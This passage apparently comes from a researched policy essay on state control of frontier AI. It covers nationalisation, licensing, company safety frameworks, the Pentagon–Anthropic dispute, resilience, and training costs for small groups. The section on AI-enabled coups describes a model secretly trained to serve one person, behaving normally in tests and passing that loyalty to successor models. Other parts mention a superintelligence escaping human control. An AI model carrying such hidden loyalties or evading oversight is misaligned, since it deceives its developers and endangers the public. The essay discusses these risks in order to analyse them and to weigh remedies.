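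The government could not run such a policy yet, so most of IFP's 23 recommendations are about getting ready. One is to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. Others include laws on transparency and whistleblowers, and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what its chips are doing. Without verification, a company that slowed down could lose its lead to one that cheated. IFP also wants to avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. These steps are modest given how serious the letter's claims are, but most would be useful even if the claims were wrong.

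### Public ownership and a single project

The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes much further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), calling for the United States to nationalise the AI companies without compensating their owners. He argues that most people cannot see inside the labs, so they cannot tell whether the companies are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud by exaggerating what they have. He thinks the owners are unfit to hold the technology in either case, and that whether the public or a few rich men should control it is a question of sovereignty. He would use the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence.

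*Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) sets out the case made by the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett for nationalising parts of the AI industry. They argue that advanced AI is dangerous in the wrong hands, that a handful of firms could turn economic power into political power, and that the firms' success rests on publicly funded research. They compare AI to nuclear technology, which states control everywhere. Khanna replies that states can guard uranium but not code that is already on millions of laptops, and that state-owned labs would probably be slower and less capable. He would have the state regulate the industry rather than own it. But he concedes that the case for public ownership is strongest for the most powerful models, which are the ones at issue here. His objection that state-owned labs would be slower also carries little weight with people who think progress is too fast.

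Nationalisation changes who owns the labs, but doesn't make their models safer. Hastings-Woodhouse looks at what a government would have to do to make them safer if it brought development into a single project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether it should, and warns that a careless project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. The government might not need to formally nationalise the labs. Under the Defense Production Act, it might be able to take up so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute whether it could do this without Congress or the courts.

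She proposes seven safety features. Technical staff would have to report dangerous capabilities to their superiors and would have a protected channel for dissent. Either staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to block the training of a new model, and separate auditors would check how the project managed its risks. Other teams would follow foreign projects and develop ways to verify international agreements. A plan for automated research would limit what AI systems could do without human approval.

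Most of these features would also make sense in a private company. A state project could back them with law, but it would also put the most powerful AI under a single authority, which is the main worry of opponents of state control. Barnett and Scher, whose ratings appear earlier, thought an American state-run project would still carry a high risk of losing control of the AI.

### The companies' side

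The companies can point to the safety frameworks they publish. These usually list capabilities that would trigger a response, such as stricter security or a halt to development. They also set how often the company will test for them. As of September 2025, OpenAI's framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. Effective compute counts improvements in methods as well as raw computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse found that some of the triggers were vague. xAI, for example, had named the tests it would use, but not the scores that would make it act.

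In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed with the White House on a plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes this as self-regulation. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the plan is still "nonbinding", and an auditor hired by the company is in a weaker position than an inspector the company cannot dismiss.

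The industry also has some legal duties. California has had a transparency law for frontier AI since 2025, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) examines how the state is putting it into practice. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. Stix and colleagues reviewed over 20 American and European laws and bills and found that in most cases the word "deploy" could be read to include internal use. A 2023 US executive order required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share the results of their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

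The companies' best argument may be that self-interest leads them to guard weights that cost so much to produce. After the cryptography findings, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had tightened security around their most capable models. But Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that companies may be unable to stop theft by determined states without government help. Security against theft also does not stop a model from misbehaving inside the company, or an executive from misusing it.

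It seems wrong to call cults and cartels a distraction when it comes to security, because a group that can't train a frontier model has the most to gain from stealing one. An inspector who checks a company's security is therefore also protecting the public from these groups.

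## The case against state control

Plans to inspect AI companies, nationalise them or halt their work rest on the assumption that a government with more power over AI would use that power to make people safer. Opponents doubt this for two reasons. Some fear the state more than they fear any cult or company. Others think no government can keep a general-purpose technology away from dangerous people without unacceptable sacrifices, and would rather work on making society harder to harm.

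### Governments as the greater danger

Bostrom's proposal for wearable surveillance cameras is the easiest to criticise. One critic accepts that a civilisation-destroying invention may be coming, but asks whether a worldwide surveillance state would lower the risk or raise it. The critic notes that states caused the human-made disasters that came closest to Bostrom's threshold, the death of 15% of the world's population. By the critic's figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of humanity, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of their own people. A single world government would end wars between states, but in many of the worst cases governments killed or starved their own subjects.

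This history can't settle the dispute over what would happen if small groups got a weapon that could kill on that scale, because they have never had one.

The rest of the critic's argument is about incentives that would apply even to rulers who aren't wicked. To stop every dangerous invention for centuries, a government has to stay in power that long, which gives it a reason to crush the many people who would resent constant surveillance. It also has a reason to hold back economic change, since newly rich groups tend to demand a share of power. It needs better weapons than anyone else in case a region breaks away, and AI to interpret what billions of cameras record, so it could end up seeking the inventions its founders wanted to suppress. The critic finds it baffling that a plan to reduce catastrophic risk would let an AI system watch nearly everything people do and send out armed officers.

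Rulers might also care about something narrower than humanity's survival. Few states have a national carbon tax, and most subsidise cars and fossil fuels. The critic concludes that a government can have the power to solve a shared problem and still not solve it.

The critic would instead speed up invention in general, because most dangerous technologies have antidotes. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment, for example, would reduce the harm from an engineered germ. Suppose an antidote arrives two years after the danger, and each year without it carries a 10% chance of disaster. The total risk is then 19%. If all invention went twice as fast, the gap would last one year and the risk would be 10%. Dangerous inventions would also arrive twice as often, so the risk per decade would hardly change, but humanity would face less total risk before reaching a safer state.

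This works only if people survive long enough to find a defense. It wouldn't help against a superintelligence that escapes control the first time somebody builds one, and more projects would then mean more chances of that happening.

The critic objects to the world state, but thinks a more modest international effort to police the riskiest technologies, similar to the agreements that restrain nuclear weapons, could bring some easy gains. The chip tracking that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would probably fall within such an effort. The critic also warns that regulators could slow protective technologies along with dangerous ones, which is a real problem in AI because safety and capability research overlap.

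### How a few officials could take over

The previous section described executives who use their company's AI to seize power. Government officials could also use AI to seize power, and they already have an army. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper explains how a very small group, or even one person, might overthrow an established democracy.

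A president could order the armed forces and security agencies to replace staff with AI systems because the systems are cheaper and better, and require the systems to put the president's orders above everything else. Each replacement would remove someone who might have refused an illegal order, though no single step would look like a coup. Once the AI systems could hold the capital without human help, the president could ignore an election.

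A system might also have a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI project could train a model to serve him secretly while it behaves normally in tests. If that model helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them without their other developers knowing. An army that bought such systems might discover the loyalty only when they turned against the government.

Davidson and his co-authors also worry that officials could exploit exclusive access much as the executives would. If only the officials had the best systems, they could spend months gathering power before anyone else had comparable help to resist them.

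This forecast is about AI that can replace soldiers and officials, so there are no real cases to check it against. But it is specific, and the remedies follow from it fairly directly. The paper recommends that developers audit models for secret loyalties and make them refuse to help with a coup. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and that several parties have access to the most capable models. Another of its recommendations is closer government oversight of AI companies, so citing the paper as a reason to leave those companies alone misuses it.

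### One project or several

Concentrated power is also the main objection to a state-run project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, compares a single Western project with several competing ones. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The note's best guess, presented as very uncertain, is that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good.

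A merger would remove the rival experts who might notice a hidden loyalty and have a reason to expose it. It would also weaken everyone outside the project, because a monopoly can keep its best systems to itself, whereas competing companies have to sell theirs to keep up. And the project would grow closer to the government, partly because a president can work more closely with one project than with five.

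A government could soften these effects by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or by barring the project from political lobbying. Forethought expects such rules to be fragile, because a monopoly would share its systems only while the policy lasted, whereas competing companies have to share theirs to survive.

State control could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling all American chips might give the country a longer lead, and so more time to slow down when AI becomes dangerous. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to hold the Americans back by blockading Taiwan. American leaders who had justified the project as necessary to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause.

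The case for a merger is stronger on security, the issue most relevant to hidden groups. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, though thieves would have a stronger motive to try. China is capable and highly motivated, so it might steal the model anyway, but less capable thieves would find it harder. Someone worried mainly about terrorists obtaining a model therefore has a reason to favour a merger, even though the same analysis leans against one overall.

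Some readers thought Forethought had been too generous to the idea of having several projects. They argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, and that each extra project adds people who might leak or spy. Forethought expects regulation to limit racing between companies, but rules strong enough to do so might in effect be central control. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against a single project, also concedes that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to maintain.

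A more basic reply is that someone will hold this power in any case. If the state doesn't, a few company executives may, and voters can't remove them. An elected government answers to courts and a legislature, though it could use AI to escape their control. This is a good reply to people who simply prefer companies, but it works less well against Forethought, which worries that a single project would merge state and corporate power.

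### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used its power against a developer that had asked for limits on how its AI could be used. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

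Courts disagreed about whether the designations were lawful. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

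Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had already cited the designation as a worrying example of state control over AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Anthropic had asked for limits on two tools that would be very useful to an aspiring dictator, and the government responded with a label normally associated with untrustworthy suppliers.

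But the government's argument is also serious. A general who relies on a model that its maker can alter has good reason to worry, and the maker could plant the kind of hidden loyalty that Davidson and his co-authors describe. Many people would add that a private company shouldn't decide which weapons an elected government may use. Neither point fully justifies the designation, though, because a government that distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it.

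In this dispute the government acted as a customer, under laws on what it may buy. It used none of the forms of control in this debate, such as a licence or a state-run project, so abolishing AI regulation would not have protected Anthropic. But if the company had also needed a licence to train its next model, officials would have had another way to pressure it.

### The price of control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the economic case against both full nationalisation and part-ownership in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He was responding to proposals such as Senator Bernie Sanders's call for the government to own half of the large AI companies. Two days later, President Trump announced that his administration was exploring equity stakes in such companies, according to Truth on the Market's *Don’t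 Put the Government on the Cap Table*.

Thierer expects that if the government owned part of AI companies, officials would choose which firms and designs succeed, and firms would put their effort into pleasing officials. He expects this to slow innovation and cause the United States to lose ground to its rivals. He also fears for free speech, because officials could influence what AI models tell people. He notes that the government used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. It could similarly use a stake in an AI company to pressure the company over a model's political answers.

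Some of his best examples are about regulation rather than ownership. In the 1970s the economist Alfred Kahn ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the routes and prices of American airlines. He concluded that the board served the existing airlines so well that only abolishing it would help passengers. More recently, the head of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. In both cases, officials abused or misdirected their power over private companies, so the examples count against licensing AI companies as well as owning them.

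The airline example has a good answer, because when Congress abolished Kahn's board, it kept a separate agency that certifies aircraft as safe. A licence for AI could likewise cover the security of model weights and the results of dangerous-capability tests, without regulating prices, products or political opinions. Thierer himself accepts generally applicable regulation. The broadcasting example is harder to answer, because officials can always find a safety reason for punishing a company they dislike, so a licensing law would need narrow criteria and quick appeals to an independent court.

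### Why control might keep growing

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people will misuse AI but doubt that governments can do much about it by restricting who has it. They reject the view of AI as a separate species and compare it with electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies even though both transformed society.

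Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure more extraordinary the more of these three features it has: it acts on a predicted harm before anyone has demonstrated it, it burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. They do not reject all such measures, but they want stronger reasons for the more extraordinary ones.

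Kapoor and Narayanan worry mainly that controls would escalate. They argue that nuclear controls are expensive but workable, whereas AI has no bottleneck as firm as enriched uranium, because the core methods are well known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Export controls on chips may help a country stay ahead, but they won't keep dangerous capabilities scarce for long. To keep them scarce, a government would next have to restrict open-weight models, then customers' access to other models, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. A single breakthrough that made training much cheaper could still undo all these controls. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask supporters of control to say in advance where they would stop.

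Opponents of state control also point to the US government's earlier mistake of trying to restrict encryption software. The government argued that encryption would help criminals, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. This shows that officials can badly misjudge a technology, but it is a limited guide to AI because nobody thought encryption might kill billions of people.

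### What resilience means in practice

Resilience is a system's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, but they think most of AI's effects on society will come slowly because people and organisations are slow to change. Attackers don't face that delay. As Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, a criminal can use a new model at once, while a hospital may take years to change its software.

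Their main example is cybersecurity. When self-spreading programs began to cause billions of dollars of damage on the early internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their software automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Some of the testing tools were far better than humans at finding flaws, and anyone could download them, including criminals. Defenders still gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Adapting was painful, though, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

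The equivalent for AI would be to give schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices the defences that big technology companies already have. Friendly experts would use AI to attack these systems to find weak points before criminals do, and rewards for reporting flaws would cover much more than technology companies' products.

The cryptography findings of December 2026 show how resilience and restriction can work together. Moving the internet to stronger codes builds resilience but takes time, and Anthropic and OpenAI gave defenders some of that time by withholding their methods. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this kind of delay, saying that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare if governments and companies do it well.

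The defences against a biological attack are mostly in laboratories and supply companies, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Kapoor and Narayanan would make companies that sell synthetic biological material screen their orders better, and track who has access to dangerous substances. They would also ask trusted experts to look for gaps in these defences. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI. They would often need legal force, so a resilience policy still gives the state a role. The state would regulate biology suppliers and fund hospital security instead of deciding who may build a model.

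### Whether a ban on superintelligence is such a large step

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI's campaign against superintelligence, think people exaggerate how much power a ban would give governments. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, they point out that governments already regulate an enormous number of things and have banned dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. They argue that banning one more research programme would matter a great deal to the AI industry but add very little to state power. Their ban would also apply to governments, so it would not create the state monopoly on superintelligence that Forethought fears.

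They argue for acting early, while leading models still depend on huge numbers of specialised chips and inspectors can leave ordinary people alone. If chips and methods keep improving, they suggest, a laptop might be enough for serious AI development in ten years.

That answers part of the worry about escalation, but it also enlarges the ban. To keep laptops from becoming dangerous, governments would have to limit progress in chips and AI methods for as long as the ban lasted. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues restricts research into better training methods. Telling scientists what they may study and publish goes further than inspecting data centres, and is the kind of expansion Kapoor and Narayanan predict. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the alternative is extinction. If they are right, the restrictions are clearly justified, but they look very severe if superintelligence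 is unlikely or controllable.

### When one success cannot be undone

Resilience works best against harms from which people can recover. A city can restore its power grid after a cyberattack and learn from what went wrong, but a pandemic that kills billions, or a superintelligence that escapes human control, might leave no chance to try again. *AI is not normal technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, identifies biology as the most concrete catastrophic risk.

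Suppose that an attacker must get past three independent obstacles, each of which stops half of all attempts. Only one attempt in eight succeeds, which would be a great improvement for ordinary crimes. But if ten groups each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 74%. If each obstacle stopped 90% of attempts instead, the chance would be only about 1%. Where failure is irreversible, defences could therefore protect people only if they were very good. The calculation also assumes that the obstacles are independent, which they would not be if an AI helped an attacker past all three.

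Governments and companies aren't close to having very good defences. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks, so the systems that most need resilience may be acquiring new weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that their programme needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government is bad at all three. Restricting a few companies is easier, which is a difficulty for their argument. Their best answer is that restrictions will eventually fail, and that a country which relied on them alone would then be defenceless.

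Resilience helps much less against a superintelligence, because the AI could look for a way around each defence faster than people could repair it. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect such a system to arrive and overwhelm every human institution. Most of the disagreement about resilience comes from different expectations about whether this will happen.

### Which forms of control the objections reach

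Few of these objections apply to every kind of state control. The table gives a rough judgement of how strong each objection is against each of the four rungs.

| Objection | Reporting | Licensing with inspection | State-run project | International halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few people could use AI to seize power | None; reporting helps | Weak, if courts can overrule the licensing body | Strong | Weak, if the halt binds states too |
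| A surveillance state could be worse than the danger it prevents | None | Weak | Moderate | Strong, if enforcement reaches ordinary computers |
| Officials would favour friends and punish critics | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Control would leak, and governments would keep extending it | None | Moderate; strong if every new model needs approval | Moderate | Strong |

These arguments do little to weaken the case for reporting. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency and auditing among the measures they and their opponents agree on, although at the time of writing they had seen no concrete federal action on either.

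A licence is more open to misuse by officials, though how much more depends largely on what it covers. Officials gain a great deal of say over what models tell people if every model needs approval before release, but little if a company must only protect its weights from theft.

The state-run project could begin with a handful of companies and their existing data centres, but it puts the most powerful AI in very few hands. A halt that binds governments avoids that monopoly, though it has to reach every country and keep working as chips and methods improve.

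## Whether a small group can train a powerful model

For a hidden group, training a powerful model would be more expensive than stealing or downloading one. Whether a small group can do it depends on how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous model and how fast that amount is falling.

### What the leading companies spend

The largest training run that outsiders have been able to estimate was for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI reports that training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But newer models don't always take more. According to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including post-training, and that many took considerably less. The largest Claude models may well have taken more, according to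 a reply to the post.

Epoch AI converts FLOP into dollars by working out how many chip-hours a run takes and multiplying by the hourly price:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An H100 chip can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. If the chips achieve 40% of that speed and rent for $2 an hour each, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 29,000 H100s running for 100 days, and costs about $140 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* estimates that the most expensive run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

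The final training run is only part of an AI company's spending on compute. Companies use most of their research compute for experiments, and they also need chips to serve customers. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and other infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

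Even well-funded companies struggle to match this. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. The essay covers three ways a developer with a tenth of the compute might try to make up the difference by using it better.

One way a small group could train a powerful model is to invent better methods faster than the leaders do. Poorer labs have a reason to take risks on methods that save compute, and DeepSeek has had successes. But inventing methods takes experiments, which require compute. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

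A small group can also copy the leaders' inventions. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But the leaders can copy other groups' inventions too, and a lab that copies a method still needs perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the leaders make further progress.

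The third is to train on answers generated by a rival's model. Epoch AI thinks this helps most, and guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. The savings can be much larger for a developer who wants the model to have only one narrow skill. This is worrying because a group planning an attack may not care whether its model can do anything else.

### What a few million dollars buys

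In *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, Vergnes (2026) describes a small model that he built in his evenings and trained in 43 hours on eight rented chips. It easily beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a standard set of tests, but nobody could cause a catastrophe with it. Training took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 65,000 times less than a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, is far more ambitious. In August 2026 it started training a model with 535 billion weights on chips donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. The model uses only 23 billion of those weights for any one piece of text, which makes training much cheaper. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports a planned total of about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over three months, on 11 Nvidia systems with 72 chips each. At the rental prices assumed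 above, that computing would cost about $4 million.

The Marin team first trained four much smaller versions, using about 1% of the final compute, and found and fixed a fault that might have ruined the main run. A small developer can therefore use a little compute to avoid some expensive failures. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) schedules the end of pre-training for 1 December. The project publishes its code, data recipe and training curves as it goes, but it would still be illegal under the international halt that Scher and colleagues drafted, which bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

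Better training methods let a group build a stronger model for the same money. Magic, a start-up that wants to automate AI research, matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times less compute, at a cost of around $500,000. A base model has been through pre-training only, and the test measured how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) adds that a second run, at about $4 million, did better on such tests than every base model available for download. A base model would also need post-training to carry out long tasks.

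A wealthy cult or a large criminal gang could afford sums like these, and the chips are available to rent. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But a model trained on this budget would be roughly as good as the open-weight models that anyone can download, so a group has little reason to train its own unless companies stop releasing weights.

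### Training over the internet

A group could also pool many people's machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes this decentralised training, which aims to have no central party in charge, from what the largest companies do when they link their own data centres.

Slow internet connections used to rule out training a large model across separate sites. In the simplest method, each site trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the data. After each batch, the sites exchange their changes to the weights so that the copies stay identical. Special cables make this exchange quick inside a data centre, but a home connection uploads only about 60 million bits a second. At that speed, one exchange for a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take about eight days. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training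 over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training the model this way would take about 235,000 exchanges, or 5,000 years.

The main remedy is for sites to exchange data less often. With DiLoCo, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes, which cuts traffic up to 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. Sites can also shrink each message by rounding the numbers, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later. The loss of quality grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight lowers quality about as much as losing a third of the compute, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

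Epoch AI concluded that slow connections probably won't limit decentralised training runs any time soon, and that finding enough chips is the harder problem. In December 2025 the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models. Their compute had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier models. If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close around the middle of 2031.

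Even the optimistic calculation gives a date after this decade, and Epoch AI doubts that decentralised networks can gather so many chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, simulated proteins for medical research. At its peak it could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. Bitcoin's network suggests a higher figure. Its owners have spent about $30 billion on equipment, and the same money could pay for an AI data centre able to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates from these two cases that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of between 30 and 3,000, a range so wide that the estimate is of limited use. Kryś and colleagues point out that large companies could also adopt any technique that worked well.

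The most impressive run since then trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026, *Covenant-72B*) let anyone with suitable hardware join and used a blockchain, a shared public ledger, to reward contributors. At least 70 contributors took part over the whole run, and about 17 contributed to a typical update. The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged compressed changes to the weights for 70 seconds, so the chips were busy almost 95% of the time.

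Covenant-72B scored about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. But *ImportAI 449* notes that LLaMA 2 came out in 2023, so the network was about three years behind one company's open-weight model. Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which hardly extends the range that Epoch AI had already reported. Staying on the 20-fold trend would require a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2027.

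Anyone could join in principle, but each contributor needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together rent for about $50 an hour. Each contributor also held a full copy of the model, so a cult that trained this way on strangers' machines would be giving those strangers its weights.

A later experiment reduced the hardware requirement. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes splitting a model with 100 billion weights across single chips in five American data centres, so that no machine had to hold all of it. The network used 48 older chips that rent for as little as $1.25 an hour each, and trained at about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one building. The team was testing the system and stopped after two days. It processed 9,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second, and at that rate would have needed almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on.

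| Training run | Approximate FLOP | How many times smaller than Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B, over the internet | 7 × 10²⁰ | 750,000 |
| Vergnes's model, eight rented chips | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 330,000 |
| Covenant-72B, over the internet | 5 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
| Marin, 792 donated chips | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 185 |
| Most Claude models of 2026, upper limit | 10²⁶ | 5 |

Marin used over five times as much compute as the best decentralised run, on chips that would fit in one room. For now, a group with a few million dollars would do better renting ordinary data-centre chips than recruiting volunteers. Decentralised training becomes more attractive if somebody is monitoring the data centres.

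Post-training may also be easier than pre-training to spread across many machines. In reinforcement learning, one form of post-training, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Separate machines can generate these attempts using slightly outdated copies of the model, so they need to communicate less. One 2025 project used over 800 machines this way. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, who thought it almost impossible to train a frontier model across ordinary computers but was much less sure about reinforcement learning.

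### The same result with less compute

Algorithmic progress is a bigger threat to compute limits than decentralised training, because it reduces the compute a group needs. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. Once training methods are 100 times more efficient, it will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the cost will fall from $140 million to $1.4 million even if chip prices stay the same. Methods would reach that point in about 4.2 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 3) if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, or about 1.1 years if it improves 60-fold a year.

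| Yearly improvement | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The two thresholds come from Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. If the fastest estimate were right and research continued freely, the resources needed for a capability that now takes a frontier company's resources would fall below both thresholds within about two years.

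Barnett's extreme case is a dangerous model that someone can train on a single gaming graphics card. He thinks controlling compute would probably stop working at that point. A good card might perform 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 3 × 10²¹ in a year. To bring a training run of 10²⁶ operations down to that level, methods would need to become about 30,000 times more efficient. That would take a little over nine years at the slow rate and two and a half at the fast one. The slower estimate is close to the ten years that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest for laptops. Both estimates extend the trends a long way, and a single card might not have enough memory anyway.

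The estimates differ so widely partly because "a given capability" can mean many things. In Magic's results, for example, its training recipe was 21 times as efficient as DeepSeek V4 Pro's for predicting mathematics papers, 48 times for private computer code, and 127 times for worked solutions to maths problems. The choice of test alone therefore changes the estimate sixfold. The estimate also depends on which model is used for comparison. Against a smaller DeepSeek model, the gain on mathematics papers was only 12-fold.

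Tests on small models also show less progress, because some inventions, including the transformer (the design behind modern language models), save a larger share of compute in large training runs. Estimates also depend on whether they include better data and post-training or only better pre-training. Reasoning methods gave a much bigger boost than most other inventions, so progress looks much faster in a period that includes them. The 60-fold rate could be real for a year or two but not last.

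A hidden group can benefit from a method only once it knows about it, and leading companies keep many of their methods secret. The AlphaFold 2 and reasoning-model cases suggest that this secrecy delays competent outsiders by months, though a group that has cut itself off from other researchers would presumably take longer.

backslashN draws a gloomy conclusion from Anthropic's disclosure. If frontier models need only 10²⁶ FLOP, then agreements that rely on tracking compute may soon miss dangerous projects. The worry is reasonable for a rogue company or a government. For a small hidden group it seems premature, because 29,000 chips running for 100 days are still very hard to afford.

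### Skilled people and automated researchers

Chips and published methods are of little use without people who can make a large training run work. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so even a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. Repeating what others have done takes less talent but has still usually required a large team of specialists.

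Mirendil, an American start-up, trained a powerful coding model with one researcher. *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes how the researcher pre-trained it in three and a half months using AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents wrote over 99% of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed failures. The computing, including what the agents used, cost less than $10 million. The model ranked second of five at predicting code from seven outside projects. *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026) reports that it beat DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model and was trained using only public data, with no answers from other models.

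The human still decided which ideas to pursue and which results to trust. Mirendil's founders had worked at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, so the company probably had much better judgement than a cult would. Mirendil believes the bottleneck is moving from expert labour to compute, data and judgement.

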